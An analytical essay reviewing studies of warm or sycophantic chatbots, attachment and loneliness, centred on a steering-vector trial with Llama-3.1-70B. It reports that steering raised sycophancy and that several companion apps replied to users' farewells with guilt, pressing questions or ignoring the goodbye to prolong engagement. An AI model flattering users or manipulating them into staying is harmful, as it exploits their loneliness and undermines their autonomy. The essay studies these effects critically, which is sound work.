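A recommender system can offer a lonely man videos of other people, while a chatbot can answer him, keep a record of what he said yesterday and send him messages saying that it missed him. The app may relieve a loneliness he already had, or the conversations may form an attachment that only the app can satisfy, so that part of the comfort he gets each evening is relief from having been without it since the night before. Either way, he will open the app every night, say that it helps him and be upset if the company closes it.

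In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to observe such an attachment as it formed. They randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot and measured over four weeks how much people liked it and how much they wanted more of it, a distinction taken from addiction research.

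### A dial for warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues changed those numbers directly in Llama-3.1-70B, a downloadable model far smaller than the leading ones:

1. They generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that seeks a relationship with the user and a reply that avoids one. The first kind might joke, express emotion or claim experiences that a computer can't have had.
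2. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when a program adds it to the activations in one layer, and less likely when the program subtracts it.
3. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to set its strength:

steered activations = original activations + (λ × steering vector)

The model was cold and formal at λ = −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with λ, and its text stayed coherent.

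A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can weaken its effect by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this midway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though the steering was somewhat stronger than in the trial.

Besides changing the model's warmth, raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 increased its score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, from 37 to 89 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether people became attached to the warmth or to the agreement.

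In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings from −1 to 1, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

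### What changed in four weeks

The table compares people who had the two warm settings with people who had the two cold ones. The first five rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, whole month | +0.22 |
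| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 |

The differences in helpfulness and health weren't statistically significant, so the warm models lost most of their early advantage. Yet people who used them were sadder to say goodbye and more inclined to seek AI company in future. Warm models also improved people's mood slightly just after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and didn't lead to less depression, anxiety or loneliness.

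Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at 1, perhaps because people dislike a machine constantly talking about its feelings. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were warmer on average, and the typical 2025 model scored about the same as their own model at λ = 0.28.

The researchers fitted two lines for each person, one to ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was and the other to sadness at parting, their measure of wanting. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

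| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23 per cent who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm model to political conversations with a cold one, there was one extra person for every 11.

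Most people with this pattern would probably have shown it anyway. Combined with the odds ratio in the paper, one in 23 implies that about 25.0 per cent of people with warm models showed it, against 20.7 per cent of those with cold ones:

1 ÷ (0.250 − 0.207) ≈ 23

Warmth therefore accounts for roughly one in six cases among people who had warm models. For warmth combined with emotional topics, the shares are about 27 and 18 per cent, so the corresponding fraction is about a third.

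### Warm compared with cold

In the four-week trial, the gap of 5.83 points in intentions may mean that warm models made people keener on AI companionship, or that cold models put them off it. Intentions were higher at 0.5 than at the middle setting of 0, which is weak evidence that warmth raised them. But everyone, including the people at 0, talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show what their intentions would have been without one.

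The health results have the same limitation. They suggest that warmth added nothing measurable, but the difference between groups would be zero whether daily conversation had helped everyone equally, harmed everyone equally or done nothing.

The single-exposure study comes closer to what we need, because its participants went a month without the chatbot. Warmth made no significant difference to their intentions at the end of that month, with a gap of only 1.29 points. One conversation may not be enough to change what people want. But the researchers asked these participants a month after their only conversation, and asked those in the other study right after their last one, so the effect may instead fade with time. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and they warn against treating comparisons between the studies as causal.

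Sadness at parting is also an awkward measure of wanting. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. In the first three weeks, they could expect to talk again on Monday. In the last week they couldn't, and most of the rise in sadness came then, whether the model was warm or cold. The table might therefore show wanting rising in someone whose attachment stayed the same. This weakens the claim that attachment kept growing, but not the 6-point difference between warm and cold models, since both groups faced the same ending.

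The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end they offered participants the chance to say goodbye to the model, which took time and earned no extra pay, and 44 per cent accepted. But averaged over the settings, people with warm models weren't significantly more likely to accept than people with cold ones.

It would also be wrong to conclude that people wanted something they had stopped liking. Warm models were still the more engaging ones after twenty sessions. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while those of cold models rose by 0.19, so between the first session and the twentieth:

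warm: 19 × −0.17 = −3.2 points

cold: 19 × 0.19 = +3.6 points

More than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold models. This is very different from the behaviour of the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they had called worthless.

A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. Random assignment spread these participants across the groups, so they don't bias the comparison. But other chatbots may already have changed what they wanted.

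The trial is good evidence that designers can make people more attached to a chatbot by changing its manner, because the groups differed only in the setting of the dial. It says much less about how much of people's desire for AI company comes from using chatbots at all. To find that out, researchers would need a group with no chatbot and a follow-up some weeks after the others lost theirs. Suppose people's loneliness, from 0 to 100, averages 34 while they use a chatbot and 46 a month after they lose it, and 40 in the group that never had one. Then:

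relief: 46 − 34 = 12

net benefit: 40 − 34 = 6

created deficit: 46 − 40 = 6

If loneliness only went back up to 40, the chatbot would have relieved loneliness that people had anyway. The researchers should also offer everyone the chatbot at that point and see who makes more effort to get it, because people can want an app without being any lonelier when they lose it.

### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

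*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that 19.5 per cent of app-store reviews of Replika, a companion app, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent for ChatGPT. Reviewers who mentioned it also gave higher ratings. This suggests that many users were lonely before they started using the app, though they wrote their reviews afterwards.

The same researchers then randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 after either kind of conversation. It didn't change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. In a later experiment, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a formal assistant built on the same model. Feeling heard seems to explain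 most of the difference.

These people reported their loneliness before they had spent a few minutes with the chatbot, so the chatbot can hardly have created it, and the relief seems real. De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week to see whether the relief lasts. For 15 minutes a day, 314 people talked to the chatbot, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Among those who used the chatbot, loneliness was on average 5.9 points lower after a session than before it. But loneliness also fell over the week in the group without a chatbot, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring.

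A deficit created by the companion should be easiest to see just before each session, when people had gone a day without talking to it. The paper's estimates imply that loneliness at that point fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 in the group without a chatbot. So a week of daily conversations apparently did little to reduce loneliness the next day, but there is also no sign of a growing deficit like the one a regular coffee drinker wakes up with.

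Other trials have also failed to find lasting relief. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial in which the university's researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by about nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. First-semester students are especially likely to benefit from meeting one another, so the gap might be smaller for a housebound 80-year-old.

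In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the study, the researchers checked how much each group still used its assigned activity, much as economists check usage after a free trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

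That result counts against the idea that companion apps create a strong desire in most people who try them. But word games are also good at bringing people back, and the researchers assigned participants their activity. Drugs cause addiction in only some of the people who take them, and if companion apps are similar, a trial with 183 people could easily miss a strong effect on a few.

A chatbot can also meet a need without anyone wanting more of it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot that tried to change how they thought about the breakup or to questionnaires alone. It reports a sustained reduction in distress after the session. The distress came from the breakup, and the treatment didn't require people to come back.

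### Whom people would turn to next

A chatbot might change whom people want to talk to without making them lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, bears on this. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the 981 who complied. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

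After adjusting for scores at the start, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But people chose how long to talk, and someone whose friend moved away in the second week might well have become lonelier and chatted more. Loneliness dropped slightly on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop.

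*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study preferences. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
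| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is better evidence of a constructed preference than the results for heavy users, because people didn't choose their topic. Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people want to confide in it, while merely having it available for a month did not. However, the personal group was already much keener on AI than the non-personal group at the start, by more than chance would usually produce in groups of about 330. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were analysed, so the groups may have lost different kinds of people. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which helps but may not fully solve the problem.

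Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it again, but their counts of what people chose beforehand suggest a different emphasis.

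| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking with a person cut the share who preferred AI by about 17 percentage points, while talking with an AI hardly changed it. People had expected the stranger to be more judgmental than he or she was. This looks like discovery, and it resembles the rough test of offering a lonely man good company elsewhere to see whether he still wants the app. Many of these people stopped preferring AI after five minutes with a person. But they weren't long-standing users of a companion app, whose preference might be much harder to change.

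A chatbot may also become more attractive by making other people seem worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged them. A fourth group used no AI. People with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. They were also nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

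The difference in satisfaction is small, but it's the kind of effect you would expect if getting used to a chatbot made ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. A man who gets used to immediate agreement may begin to notice how much explaining his wife requires. He already wanted to be understood, but he may be newly dissatisfied with how well she understands him. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the agreeable and neutral chatbots as the weeks went by, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial the sense of being understood declined. The two trials used different models and asked different questions, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

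### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a browser extension to block more than thirty AI services for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The block lasted one day in one group and two weeks in the other.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they got AI back, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their general emotional state didn't change significantly during the break, so there was no obvious withdrawal. They later reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but ChatGPT records from the people who shared them showed no significant difference.

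Of the participants, 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only about 3 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these results provide little evidence about attachment to companions. They suggest that a chatbot can make people lonelier without offering them company. Some participants said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A woman who used to ring her mother about recipes and now asks ChatGPT may lose a weekly conversation that neither she nor her mother thought of as company.

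The comparison has weaknesses too. Twenty-six per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, and the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who would be distraught without a chatbot would probably have refused. A similar trial with devoted users of a companion app would be much more informative, though the researchers would have to watch carefully for serious distress.

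Longer studies of such users have all been observational. Folk and Dunn's *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more for company later, which supports the idea of a prior need. Those who increased their use also tended to become lonelier, as measured by a single question. But chatbot use didn't predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

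If both findings hold up, the two accounts of the lonely man may each be partly right. He would turn to the chatbot because he was lonely and become lonelier by using it, which would give him more reason to use it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. So at least some users lose the desire to use them or resist it, though nobody knows whether the 743 who didn't reply kept using them.

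### Messages at the goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six companion apps by having another AI model play the user. After four exchanges, the model sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the farewell. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that five of the six apps produced manipulative replies, and that such replies significantly increased engagement when the researchers tried them on people.

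A user who gets a manipulative message when she says goodbye to a chatbot may stay without wanting to. She may write three more messages out of politeness, guilt or curiosity, and close the app in a worse mood than if she had left right away. Researchers who record only the extra messages would count all of this as engagement. To find out whether the tactic creates a desire, they would have to randomly assign people to apps with and without these messages and see who opens the app the next day. The messages might even drive people away, and the company would then lose future visits in exchange for a few more minutes of use.

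The farewells are still evidence about the apps, because a business that simply met a need for companionship would have no reason to make leaving uncomfortable. But the messages may not be deliberate. An app might produce them because its model learned from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, or because training rewarded replies that kept people talking.

### Approval after a single conversation

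Companies commonly train chatbots by showing people alternative replies to the same message, recording which ones they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more replies of that kind. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgements typically come from single interactions, which is when warm models appeal most.

Their trial shows how large the error could be. After one conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but after the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed at any stage. A company that trained on the first engagement ratings would therefore favour warmth much more strongly than people's later opinions justify, even if everyone answered honestly and nobody at the company wanted to make users dependent.

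In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, then said which they would most like to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice. A company that trained its chatbot on these choices would make it more like the agreeable kind, which left people less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks.

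Kirk and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain why chatbots have become more sociable. That is plausible, but their data show only that newer models are warmer and that warmth makes a good first impression. Companies also choose their chatbots' personalities, and some let users pick one.

Waiting longer before asking for approval would correct part of the error, since people grew to like the cold models. Measuring whether people come back would make things worse. The warm models might well score higher again, because people who had used them were more inclined to seek AI companionship, and training a system to maximise return visits rewards it for changing its users, just as training a recommender to maximise viewing does. To find out whether its chatbot was doing people good, a company would have to ask about the rest of their lives, such as whether they had seen their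 friends that month, and ask the same questions of people who had never had the chatbot.
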